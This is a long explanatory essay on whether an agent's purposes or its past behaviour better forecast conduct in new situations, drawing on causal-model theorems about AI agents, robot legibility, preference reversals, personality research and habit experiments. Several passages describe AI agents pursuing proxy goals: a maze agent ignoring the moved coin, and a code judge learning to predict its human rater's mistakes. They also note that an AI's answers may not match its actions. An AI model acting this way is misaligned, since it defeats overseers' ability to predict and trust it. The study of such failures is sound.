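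Lewis gave a reason why conventions in particular should become norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who breaks a convention goes against her own preferences as well as other people's, and they are likely to reproach or distrust her. This gives her another reason to conform, and so gives others another reason to expect her to. Gilbert replied that such an argument shows only that conventions tend to become norms. Rational people could in theory follow one of Lewis's conventions without thinking that anyone ought to.

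A defender of forecasting from purposes can accept much of this and reply that people need to understand a norm's point to follow it intelligently. Suppose everyone keeps right, and a fallen tree blocks a driver's side of the road. If she followed the rule to the letter, she would wait behind the tree until someone removed it. An oncoming driver who understands that people keep right to avoid collisions can expect her to wait for a gap and then pull out to the left, and she can expect him to slow down. The friends in the telephone example also need to understand the point of their practice, because if they know only what they did last time, they may disagree about what would count as doing it again.

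This reply is strongest when something unusual happens. On an empty stretch of road, though, a driver can keep right out of habit, and others can predict this correctly without considering why she does it. The reply also doesn't explain how people came to be so easy to predict, which was Zawidzki's main question.

### Predictable and revealing movements

People can also make themselves easier to predict by how they move. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, studied this for robots that work alongside people. They call a movement predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the movement.

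Suppose two glasses stand close together, and an observer thinks a robot is equally likely to reach for either. The table gives the probability of each way the robot's arm might start moving.

| First movement | If it is reaching for the left glass | If it is reaching for the right glass |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight ahead | 88% | 88% |
| Wide to the left | 11% | 1% |
| Wide to the right | 1% | 11% |

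If an observer knows that the robot is reaching for the left glass, he will expect it to start nearly straight ahead. If he doesn't know, that movement leaves both glasses equally likely. A wide curve to the left is less predictable to someone who knows the goal, but it is more legible, because an observer who doesn't know can infer that the left glass is 11 times as likely as the right one, a probability of 92 per cent.

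Dragan and colleagues modelled both inferences by assuming that observers expect a robot to move efficiently, much as the infants in earlier experiments seemed to expect of agents. Their experiments supported these models and confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict. They concluded that robots would have to plan their movements differently to work smoothly with people. On their definitions, a robot has reason to take the expected path if its partner already knows the goal, and to exaggerate its movement if its partner has to infer the goal.

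Exaggerating a robot's movements can make its goal clearer, but only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a movement could depart from what an observer would expect, and tested the results on people who were new to the task. More exaggerated movements made the goal significantly easier to read within the limit, but beyond it people found the movements confusing and became significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

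One possible reason is that a very strange movement makes observers consider goals they had ignored. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the robot is reaching for something other than the glasses. Suppose also that the robot would make an enormous sweep to the left with a probability of 5 per cent if it had some other goal, but only 0.01 per cent if it wanted the left glass. After seeing such a sweep, the observer should think some other goal is about ten times as likely as the left glass.

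The drivers on the unmarked road could use the same method. If one driver moves to the right early, and further than she needs to, the other can see which side she has chosen and keep right too. If she drives all the way onto the verge, he may think she is stopping to let him choose.

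## Why can a known purpose fail to predict conduct in a new situation?

The commuter may take the bus or a taxi for the same purpose, depending on what she believes each will lead to. When a flood closes the railway, hundreds of other passengers need another way to travel. She will look for a taxi if she thinks they will fill the buses, but take the bus if she thinks most of them will stay at home. An observer who has watched her commute for forty mornings can't tell which she believes, even if she sometimes took the bus, because the railway was open on all of them.

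Sometimes a forecast fails because the agent's beliefs are false. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines a drone that delivers pizzas. If its map marks a motorway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic, which nobody would predict from its goal alone. The commuter is harder to predict than the drone because both of her possible beliefs fit every journey she has made.

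People who agree on the facts often disagree about causes. In *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) describe a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign for sales that might have happened anyway. Suppose a magazine offers this firm cheap advertising in June. The managers will probably accept if they think advertising caused the December sales, and probably refuse if they think Christmas did. They want profit and have the same December accounts in either case.

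### An observer with every advantage

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much an observer who knows an agent's purpose and past behaviour can predict about what it will do in a new situation. The paper is about AI systems, but its argument applies to any agent whose behaviour fits a consistent model of the world.

Bellot and colleagues chose assumptions that make the observer's task easy. He knows how much utility the agent got from every past result. The agent always takes the option with the highest expected utility according to its own model, and in the old environment that model gives each possible result of each action its true probability. They call this assumption about the model grounding, and suggest it may be reasonable for a program that learnt by trial and error there. The observer also has unlimited data on what follows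 each action, which he would lack if the agent, like the commuter, had only ever taken one action.

Grounding lets the observer learn the agent's beliefs about the old environment by studying that environment. If he counts how often a treatment works, he knows how often the agent thinks it works.

Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs by a structural causal model, a set of rules that each give the value of one variable from other variables and unobserved factors. To predict the effect of fixing a variable, one replaces its rule with the fixed value and leaves the other rules alone. Two models can make identical predictions while all their rules operate, but different predictions once someone replaces a rule.

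### Two models that fit every patient

In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, with the goal of helping as many patients as possible recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is recorded as 0 or 1. The patients fall into five groups of equal size, which differ in ways nobody can see, such as fitness or attitudes to health.

| Group | Blood pressure | Recovers on treatment 0 | Recovers on treatment 1 |
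|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 cures 40 per cent, so the system recommends treatment 1.

The hospital then considers using the system for patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Nothing changes for groups 1 and 4, who already had that reading. But the hospital has no record of how groups 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment when their reading is 1. Bellot and colleagues describe two models that both produce the table above but differ on these missing responses.

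| Group, with blood pressure fixed at 1 | Model A: treatment 0 | Model A: treatment 1 | Model B: treatment 0 | Model B: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recovery rate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A system that uses model A will recommend treatment 1, and one that uses model B will recommend treatment 0. Both want patients to recover, and both were right about how often each treatment worked in the old environment, so the observer can't use either fact to tell which treatment a system will choose.

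Among patients whose blood pressure was already 1, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time, so he might expect the system to prefer treatment 1 for everyone who takes the second drug. But those patients may have had that reading because they were fitter, say, and their fitness may also have helped treatment 1 work. The drug changes the other patients' blood pressure without making them fitter, and he can't tell from the system's record whether it believes this matters.

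### When the observer can rule something out

The observer can't predict the system's choice, but he can limit the range of recovery rates it could expect from each treatment. Under treatment 1, the 40 per cent of patients who already had a reading of 1 all recover. Anywhere from none to all of the other 60 per cent might recover, so the expected rate must be between 0.4 and 1. Under treatment 0, only half of the 40 per cent recover, so the expected rate must be between 0.2 and 0.8.

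In the worst case for treatment 1, the system expects 0.4 from it and 0.8 from treatment 0, a difference of −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, it expects 0.2 from that and 1 from treatment 1, a difference of −0.8. These differences are the two bounds that Bellot and colleagues report. The observer could rule out one treatment only if the other were better even in its own worst case. Both bounds are negative, so he can't rule out either. The record still narrows the possibilities, since both bounds would have been −1 without any data.

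Model B reaches the bound of −0.4 exactly. Model A gives treatment 0 a disadvantage of only 0.6, so some other model that fits the record must give treatment 0 a larger disadvantage.

For this kind of case, their first theorem reduces to a simple inequality. Let *q* be the proportion of patients who already had the reading that the drug will impose, and let *r*₁ and *r*₀ be the recovery rates among those patients under each treatment. The lowest rate the system could expect from treatment 1 is *qr*₁, and the highest it could expect from treatment 0 is *qr*₀ + 1 − *q*. The observer can rule out treatment 0 if

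*qr*₁ > *qr*₀ + 1 − *q*, or equivalently *r*₁ − *r*₀ > (1 − *q*)/*q*.

In the example, *q* is 0.4, so the two recovery rates would have to differ by more than 1.5, which is impossible. No pattern of recoveries could therefore have settled the matter. If more than two-thirds of patients had already had a reading of 1, the observed difference of 0.5 would have been enough. So a forecast from a known purpose is safest when something that was already common becomes universal in the new situation.

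The theorem also shows that the observer can do no better, because whenever the inequality fails, some model that fits the whole record would lead the system to prefer treatment 0.

With more than two options, the observer may exclude some without finding the one the agent will take. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can exclude at least one option and strongly predictable if the observer can exclude all but one. Weak predictability can be enough for a hospital that mainly wants the system never to choose a particular dangerous treatment.

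### Watching the agent in more environments

The second theorem covers an observer who has watched the agent in several environments and knows that it judged its options correctly in each. Suppose the new situation will set patients' blood pressure and diet to particular values. In the old environment, only 20 per cent of patients had both values, so the observer can't predict recovery for the other 80 per cent. If he has also seen the agent work in a clinic that put everyone on that diet, and 70 per cent of patients there had that blood pressure, the share he can't predict falls to 30 per cent.

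For each treatment, someone predicting conduct can take the highest minimum and the lowest maximum that any environment gives. An extra environment can never widen the range of possible conduct, because they can ignore it if it doesn't help.

An observer who can vary the situation in small steps can learn much more. Levine explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt that uses this method. In the treatment example, suppose someone tells the system that a randomly chosen fraction α of patients will take the second drug, and asks it to recommend one treatment for all of them. Treatment 1 is better by 0.2 for patients without the drug. Under model B it is worse by 0.4 for those with it, so its overall advantage is

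0.2(1 − α) − 0.4α = 0.2 − 0.6α.

A system that uses model B will switch to treatment 0 when α passes one-third, while one that uses model A will never switch. An observer who sees a switch at one-third can infer that the system expects treatment 0 to do better by 0.4 when everyone takes the drug, even if nobody has yet given everyone the drug.

Richens and Everitt proved that, if an agent's utility is known and it chooses well across a large enough family of changes to its environment, an observer can infer from its choices an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The agent must know about each change, and its choice must not alter the other variables that determine its utility. The proof also assumes that the observer can learn the exact probability of each action. According to Levine, how many choices the observer would need to see in practice is an open problem.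 If the agent's purpose is also unknown, this method can't recover both its purpose and its beliefs without further assumptions.

This theorem is consistent with the limits Bellot and colleagues found. An agent that has coped with many different changes has revealed its beliefs about cause and effect, but most forecasters have a record of an agent's behavior in only a few situations.

### Changes that nobody has described

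So far, both the observer and the agent have known exactly what would change. Suppose instead that the system learns only that blood pressure will behave differently at its new hospital. By the third theorem, the observer then can't rule anything out, however much data he has. The worst-case difference between any two options returns to −1, so the system might believe one treatment will always work and the other never will.

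Even a little information about the change can help. In another version of the example, the hospital plans to use the system for older patients, 90 per cent of whom have a reading of 1, compared with 40 per cent before. Nobody knows why the figure is higher. If the system is given the new figure, the bounds for patients with that reading are −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0. The observer still can't rule out either treatment, but he knows slightly more than if he had been told only that something would change.

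People often know what someone wants but can't predict what she will do, because they don't know how she interprets her situation. A manager who hears that her firm is "restructuring" may want exactly what she wanted last week, but her colleagues can't predict whether she will look for another job until they know what she takes the word to mean.

### Agents that are less than perfect

Real agents are seldom exactly right about their environment, and they don't always take the best option. Bellot and colleagues relaxed the assumptions of perfectly accurate beliefs and optimal choice in turn.

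If the system's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the bounds in the original example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. These estimates come from sampling many sets of probabilities close to the true ones and taking the worst result.

To allow for imperfect maximising, they suppose that the agent reliably rejects an option only if another seems better by more than some margin λ. To rule out treatment 0, the observer must show that the agent expects treatment 1 to do better by more than λ, even in the worst case. Suppose 90 per cent of patients already had a reading of 1, with the same recovery rates as before. The agent must expect at least 0.9 from treatment 1 and at most 0.55 from treatment 0, a difference of at least 0.35. The observer can rule out treatment 0 if λ is 0.2, but not if it is 0.4.

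An agent that makes small errors therefore becomes harder to predict by degrees. The observer loses most where he had least to spare.

### Pursuing a correlate

The observer may also be wrong about the purpose, because the agent may want something that merely coincided with the apparent aim in the old environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. An observer who thought the agent wanted the coin would have predicted every training run correctly but would have been wrong after the coin moved.

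Bellot and colleagues also applied their method to this problem. Suppose the medical system pursues its own notion of health rather than the recorded sign of recovery, and that when the record shows a recovery, the system counts the patient as healthy with at least 90 per cent probability. The bounds are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the recorded sign relates to the system's notion of health, both bounds return to −1.

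Even if the system never overlooked a recorded recovery, the first bound would be only −0.6, compared with −0.4 when it cares about the record itself. The assumption limits how often the system overlooks a recorded recovery, but not how often it counts someone as healthy when the record shows no recovery.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, say that this analysis covers only correlates that remain correlated with the observed aim after the change. That reading seems too narrow, because the 90 per cent figure describes the old environment and the bounds allow for any relationship in the new one. But they are right that a correlate can lead to very different conduct, and they show how it can do so even when an agent's training contains no mistakes.

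In an example from Friedl and colleagues, developers train a program to judge whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. The program might learn to say whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would think. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, both aims lead to the same answers there, but they lead to different answers when code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that does not favor any of the agents that perform equally well in training may produce one that predicts the engineer's opinion. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the program can learn, any program that gets the best possible marks will reproduce them.

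Their impossibility result applies only when the training method does not favour some correlates over others. Actual training methods may do so, and a forecaster who knows which correlates they favour can narrow his forecast. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents in simulated mazes. They rewarded each agent for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of the agents on a second object. An agent that reliably reaches red crosses might want red things, crosses or only red crosses. To find out which, they put the agents in mazes that each contained two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

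The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the logit rule to turn the scores into choices. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. But the scores came from choices in the new mazes, so this result doesn't show that an observer could have predicted the agents' choices from their conduct in training.

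Brown and Young used the agents' training history to predict which correlate they would pursue. Agents tended to follow shape more than colour, and a preference from the first stage of training often survived the second. A model based on such regularities predicted the preferences of agents with two stages of training, although it was fitted only to agents with one. An observer who knew how these agents had learnt could therefore make a better guess about which correlate they were pursuing than one who had only watched them succeed. The experiment used one kind of neural network and one kind of maze, so the preference for shape may not hold elsewhere.

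### How much the limits matter

The bounds describe everything an agent might do, but a forecaster who makes further assumptions can often say what it will probably do. Suppose he has no idea how well either treatment will work for the 60 per cent of patients whose blood pressure the drug will change, so he assumes that the system is equally likely to believe any recovery rate from 0 to 1, independently for each treatment. Then there is a 78 per cent chance that it will choose treatment 1. This forecast is useful, but it depends on his assumption about the system's beliefs, and a different assumption could give a different figure from the same record.

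Knowing about causes can improve the prediction. If nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery, patients who already had a reading of 1 are a fair guide to the rest. A system that knows this must expect treatment 1 to cure everyone and treatment 0 to cure half, so the observer can predict its choice with certainty. Bellot and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that nothing hidden affects both within groups of patients who share some other observed characteristic. The drug might also change which patients have that characteristic, so the observer still has a range, but a narrower one.

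The observer also needs to know what information the agent has, as in the example of the commuter and the flood. Friedl and colleagues describe a program that answers questions about the weather using a station's instruments. If the wind gauge jams at zero, a program whose purpose is to answer correctly will stop relying on the gauge only if it has information about the jam.

Even the bounds may be unreliable in some cases. Bellot and colleagues note that their models have no feedback, so the models may not suit a clinic where doctors adjust a dose as the patient's blood pressure responds. The models also assume that there is enough data to ignore sampling error and that the agent only maximises expected utility. Someone who refuses on principle to use a certain treatment may be easier to predict than the bounds suggest.

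People do hold a range of causal beliefs. Ambuehl and colleagues report an experiment by Lagnado and Sloman in which participants watched a system of three variables for 50 trials, then did no better than chance at choosing its causal structure from five options. People do better when they can intervene in a system or see the order in which things happen. In another experiment, participants could check rival causal models against summaries of the data, and three-fifths of them consistently rejected the wrong ones. An observer can therefore be more confident that someone holds the right causal beliefs if that person has had a chance to test them.

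He can also ask her what she believes. Bellot and colleagues left this option out of their analysis because an AI system's answers may not match what it does. For people, the form of the question matters. Ambuehl and Huang gave participants 100 rounds of experience with three variables, then asked how likely various results would be if someone set one variable to a particular value. The answers predicted the participants' choices well. Participants also drew diagrams of what they thought caused what, but the diagrams predicted neither their choices nor their answers.

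## How stable are ends, and how far do they govern conduct?

An observer may know what the commuter wanted last week and what she believes today, and still predict her wrongly. She may want something different in the new situation, in which case he needs to find out what she wants now. Or she may want the same thing but act from habit, in which case he can't predict what she will do even if he knows exactly what she wants.

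### Two bets and two answers

Suppose a player can place one of two bets on a roulette wheel with 36 numbers. The safe bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and one chance of losing 100. The long shot has 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 of losing 150. On average the safe bet is worth 386 points and the long shot 385.

For *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between pairs of bets like these, and later to price each bet separately. One student, whose interview the psychologists transcribed, chose the safe bet all three times he saw this pair. But he priced it at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

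If both answers came from the same utilities, he would have chosen the bet he priced higher. Choosing the bet he priced lower is called a preference reversal. An observer who had seen only his choices would have predicted his prices wrongly, and vice versa. The table shows how common reversals were across all the pairs in each of the three experiments.

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet: share of cases with a higher price for the long shot | Chose the long shot: share of cases with a higher price for the safe bet |
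|---|---|---|
| 173 people, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 people, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 14 people, selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

Careless answers can't explain this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic fitted a model in which people have one true preference but sometimes make mistakes, and it implied that the two kinds of reversal would be equally common. People also weren't indifferent between the bets. In the first experiment they rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the average was about 3 whether or not they later reversed it.

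Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that this happens because people work out the two answers differently. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little, so a large prize leads to a high price. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The ratio of the two prizes affected the prices people named but not their choices, while the difference between the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices.

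Reversals can be expensive. If the student paid 550 points for the long shot, swapped it for the safe bet he preferred and sold that for 400, he would be back where he started but 150 points poorer. The experimenters interviewed eleven of the fourteen people who had played for money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. The experimenters explained this trap to the other five, and three of them then changed an answer. The remaining two insisted that their original answers were what they felt. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among the customers of a Las Vegas casino, even for bets that lose money on average (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

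Slovic and other psychologists later concluded more broadly that people often construct a preference when asked for it instead of consulting one they already have. If so, the commuter may have no single amount she would pay to save ten minutes. An observer might get one figure by asking her and another by watching her choose between a bus and a taxi.

But the players wanted points throughout. They changed how much weight they gave to the chance of winning and the size of the prize, and the two bets were so close in value that a small change could reverse their order. Such changes make it harder to predict that someone will take the bus when a taxi is nearly as good, but they matter much less for predicting that she will try to get to work. The change is also regular enough to predict. An observer who knows that someone is about to price the bets can expect her to favor the one with the larger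 prize more than she did when choosing between them.

### Fixed tastes and changing prices

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists Stigler and Becker proposed that forecasters should almost never say that someone's tastes have changed. They treated tastes as stable over time and similar across people, and looked for a change in prices or incomes when behavior changed.

Stigler and Becker argue that a man's tastes can stay the same even when hearing music leads him to listen to more of it. In their account, he wants to appreciate music rather than to spend hours listening for their own sake, and he produces that appreciation from his time and his skill as a listener. Each hour adds to his skill, so a given amount of appreciation takes him less time than before. He therefore produces more of it, just as he would buy more of a good whose price had fallen.

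They explain heroin use in the opposite way. Suppose a user gets ten units of euphoria from ten doses, but later each dose gives only half as much. Each unit now takes two doses, so he settles for eight units, which takes sixteen doses. He gets less of the euphoria he wants and uses more of the drug, although his tastes haven't changed.

They treat habits as a way of saving effort. A shopper who compares prices before every purchase wastes time, while one who never compares them ends up paying too much. Suppose a search costs *C*, the item costs *p* just after a search, and the price she pays rises by a proportion δ with each purchase until she searches again. The number of purchases she should make between searches is then approximately

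*r* = √(2*C*/(δ*p*)).

If a search costs her $8 worth of time, lunch costs $4 and δ is 1 per cent, she should search once every twenty lunches. Going to the same café nineteen times in a row then gets her what she wants at the lowest total cost, though an observer might call it blind habit. Stigler and Becker expect people like her to ignore small or temporary changes and respond to lasting ones.

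It is hard to say what evidence could count against Stigler and Becker's thesis. They concede that behaviour which stays the same while prices and incomes change "might contradict" their approach, but they explain such behaviour by the cost of making decisions. When someone's conduct changes but prices don't, an economist can always suppose that an unseen stock of skill or knowledge has changed. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis can't be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by whether it produces useful results.

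The theory can produce testable forecasts if the forecaster says beforehand which stock has changed and how. For example, it predicts that a tax will reduce the use of a harmfully addictive good only slightly, and that of a beneficially addictive one a lot. But this sensitivity to price is also a proposed way to tell the two kinds of good apart. An observer who uses it that way can't use the same figure to test the theory, and needs some independent sign, such as whether a dose has less effect than it used to.

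They also claim that young people adapt more than old people to a lasting change because the young have longer to benefit from learning new ways, not because their tastes are more flexible. If so, a young woman who is about to leave town for good should adapt to a change there as little as an old woman does.

Preference reversals are hard for Stigler and Becker to explain because the bets, the prizes and the player's income stay the same while the answer changes. They could reply that careful pricing is hard work and that people take short cuts to save effort. Lichtenstein and Slovic say something similar, and decline to call the players irrational. But Stigler and Becker would then be giving up the assumption that matters most to a forecaster, that he can learn someone's tastes from one kind of answer and use them to predict another.

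Even so, their rule is useful in practice. When the commuter stops taking the train, an observer should check the fare and the timetable before deciding that she has lost interest in her job.

### Stable people and variable acts

Psychologists had a similar argument about personality. If people have stable traits, a child who is more talkative than most at dinner should also be more talkative than most on a walk. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that decades of research had found little such consistency. Mischel (2009) recalled that he had already met the problem in practice when he helped select some of the first Peace Corps volunteers.

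Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes Theodore Newcomb's study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp in the 1920s. Newcomb used daily records of how outgoing each boy was, such as how much of the time he talked at table. The average correlation between one situation and another was about 0.14, so a boy's rank in one situation accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in another.

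Many psychologists replied that one should average over many situations. By a standard result called the Spearman-Brown formula, if single situations correlate at *r*, two averages over *k* situations each should correlate at

*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With Newcomb's 0.14 and 21 situations, this comes to 0.77. An observer could therefore predict quite well which boys will be the most outgoing over a whole summer, but could hardly predict which will talk most at dinner on a given night.

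Mischel thought that averaging threw away useful information. In 1994 Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright published results from another summer camp, this one for children with behaviour problems. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) summarises the results. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded what the child did in five situations: when another child teased or threatened him, when another child approached him in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished him.

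The researchers compared each child with the average child in the same situation. One boy was much more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult warned him, but less so than most when another child was friendly. A second boy was most aggressive, relative to the others, when another child was friendly. To see whether such patterns lasted, they drew up two profiles of each child from separate sets of occasions. The average correlation between the two profiles was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk. If the variation had been noise, all four correlations would have been about zero.

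Mischel and Shoda describe a child's behavior with "if … then …" patterns, such as "if an adult warns him, then he shouts." These patterns are far from perfectly stable, but an observer who knows one can predict the child's behavior better than someone who knows only how aggressive he is on average.

The patterns may also be a clue to what someone wants. Mischel gives the example of two people who are equally aggressive overall. One bullies people he has power over and charms people who have power over him, while the other does the reverse. Most observers would guess that the two have different aims. *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception*, by Mendoza-Denton and Mischel, reports that observers use such patterns to infer motives.

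But a stable pattern isn't proof of an aim. A child who has learnt a separate response to each of five cues would also have a stable profile. Only in a sixth situation would we predict different behaviour under the two explanations. If the boy shouts at adults who warn him because he wants to look tough in front of his friends, he should be quieter when nobody else is there, whereas if the warning itself triggers the shouting, he should shout anyway.

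### Are goals steadier than acts?

If people keep the same goals and change their acts to suit the situation, goals should be more consistent than acts. Hettema and Hol (1996), in *The Cross-Situational Consistency of Goals*, a working paper that had not gone through peer review, tried to measure this. They gave 147 students short descriptions of fourteen situations, such as an exam, a job application and a quarrel, arranged in two parallel sets of seven. Each situation came with eighteen possible responses, three for each of six goals:

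- gaining power over people
- gaining control over objects
- getting closer to someone
- gaining knowledge
- getting someone else to act on one's behalf
- preparing for other goals

The students rated how likely they were to respond in each way, on a five-point scale from yes to no.

Hettema and Hol then calculated how well three accounts fitted each student's 252 answers, using a coefficient for which 1 would be a perfect fit. The first account was that a student favours the same goals in every situation, and it scored 0.80. The second was that each student has a distinctive pattern of goals for each situation, and it scored 0.29. The third, which they called equifinality, was that a student tries to turn different situations into the same preferred one, and it scored 0.34. They concluded that goals are consistent, and compared their 0.80 with the figure of about 0.30 that psychologists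 usually regard as the limit for consistency in behaviour.

That comparison is misleading because their 0.80 describes an average over fourteen situations, while the usual limit of 0.30 describes the correlation between single situations. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a correlation of about 0.22 between single situations would produce 0.80 over fourteen. The coefficients for the other two accounts are averages over only the two sets, so comparing them with the 0.80 is also unfair. The 0.80 also includes consistency from a general tendency to answer yes, which has nothing to do with goals.

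The questionnaire didn't measure goals separately from acts, either. It represented the goal of gaining knowledge by responses such as reading and asking for information, and the goal of getting closer to someone by greeting and complimenting them. The students reported what they would probably do, but nobody observed their actual behavior. The low score for equifinality is hard to interpret because Hettema and Hol used their own rules to decide which new situation each response would produce.

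They also cite an earlier study in which Hettema and van Bakel asked experienced architects how they would handle 30 design problems and scored three kinds of behaviour, such as gathering information about the building site. The coefficient was also 0.80. So behaviour can be as stable as goals, at least when experts describe how they would do familiar work.

It is still plausible that goals are steadier than acts, but this study doesn't establish it. A fair test would score the same people's goals and acts in the same situations, and average both over the same number of situations. It would also describe goals and acts in equal detail, because a goal as broad as "gaining knowledge" covers so many acts that it could look steady for that reason alone.

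### Acts that outlast their ends

Even a steady goal may not control what someone does. In a devaluation test, psychologists find out whether an action depends on its result by making the result unwanted and seeing whether the action stops.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran the classic version in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then used an injection to make some rats ill after eating the food they had earned, and others ill after eating the free food, so that each group came to dislike one of the two. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had come to dislike the food they used to earn pressed less than the others.

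All the rats had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The lever no longer delivered food during the test, so the rats couldn't have learnt there by trial and error that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learnt separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food was bad.

In 1982, Adams reported a limit to how far wants govern behaviour. Rats that had earned food about 100 times by pressing a lever pressed less once they disliked the food, but rats that had earned it about 500 times pressed as much as before. By then the lever itself seemed to trigger the action. For these rats, how often they had pressed in the past would have predicted their behaviour better than their dislike of the food.

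### Training habits in people

The same effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press buttons for snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. After one day of training, the volunteers pressed less for that snack, but after three days of training they kept pressing for it. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) then tried five times to show that longer training makes people's actions more habitual. Two of their experiments were attempts to repeat Tricomi's, and the other three used tasks in which people had to avoid something unpleasant or collect something valuable. In all five, longer training failed to make people more likely to continue once the result had lost its value. In 2022 a group of four laboratories again found no overall effect of the amount of training.

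This might mean that people act for ends more reliably than rats do, or that a few days of button-pressing is too little practice. A third possibility is that people do form habits in these experiments but have time to override them. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) found evidence for this. Their volunteers practised pressing particular keys in response to particular symbols for four days, and then had to learn new keys for some of the symbols. They managed this easily when they could take their time, but often pressed the old key when they had to respond within about 300 to 600 milliseconds. This was not strictly a devaluation test, because the experimenters changed which key was correct, not the value of success.

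Habits that people already have are easier to find. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they didn't like it. They ate less of the stale popcorn if they were watching in a meeting room or had to use their non-dominant hand.

So the same person's conduct may follow her ends at one moment and a habit at the next. Bao and colleagues built a simple version of this into their simulated people. Each possible action gets a score

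*U* = *wQ* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *Q* is how well the action serves the person's goal, *H* is how strong the habit is, and *w* is the weight on the goal. Stress, tiredness and mental effort reduce *w*.

For the woman whose office has moved from the third floor to the fifth, pressing 5 in the lift has a *Q* of 1 and an *H* of 0, while pressing 3 has a *Q* of 0 and, say, an *H* of 0.8. If *w* is 0.8 when she is calm, 5 scores 0.8 and 3 scores 0.16, so she presses 5. If stress halves *w* to 0.4, 5 scores 0.4 and 3 scores 0.48, so she presses 3, even though her goal hasn't changed. The formula is a design choice, not a measured law, but it shows why an observer may need to know how stressed someone is as well as what she wants.

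### Signs that an end governs an action

Two signs help show whether a forecast from an agent's purposes is likely to work. If an end governs the action, the agent should try another means when the usual one is blocked, and stop when the result loses its value. A commuter who travels in order to work should look for a bus when her train line closes, and stay at home when her office closes for a public holiday. If she sets out for the station on the holiday anyway, she is probably acting from habit.

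Both signs count only if she knows about the change. The observer should also look at what she does first, because someone who stops going after three wasted trips may simply have learnt that the trips are unrewarding, as a rat pressing a lever could.

When a route is blocked, the observer should look for a change that would serve the agent's end, given what the agent knows. Just doing something different isn't enough, since a fly at a closed window also changes direction, but its new paths are no better than the old one. Failing to change is weaker evidence of habit, because the agent may not know another route or may think it isn't worth taking. A small obstacle is a poor test because the agent may not think it worth avoiding. Stigler and Becker's shopper would put up with a slightly more expensive lunch, but she should leave the café if it doubled its prices.

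An agent can keep doing something after the obvious reason for it has gone, because it also serves other ends. If the commuter still takes the train on her day off, she may be meeting a friend in town. The observer can test this by removing that reason too and seeing whether she still goes.

He should also watch her in conditions like those in which he wants to predict her behavior. The volunteers who pressed the right key when they had time often pressed the wrong one when hurried. Similarly, a commuter who passes both tests on a quiet Sunday may still walk to a closed station on a Monday when she is late.

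## Which has forecast better after a change, purposes or past behaviour?

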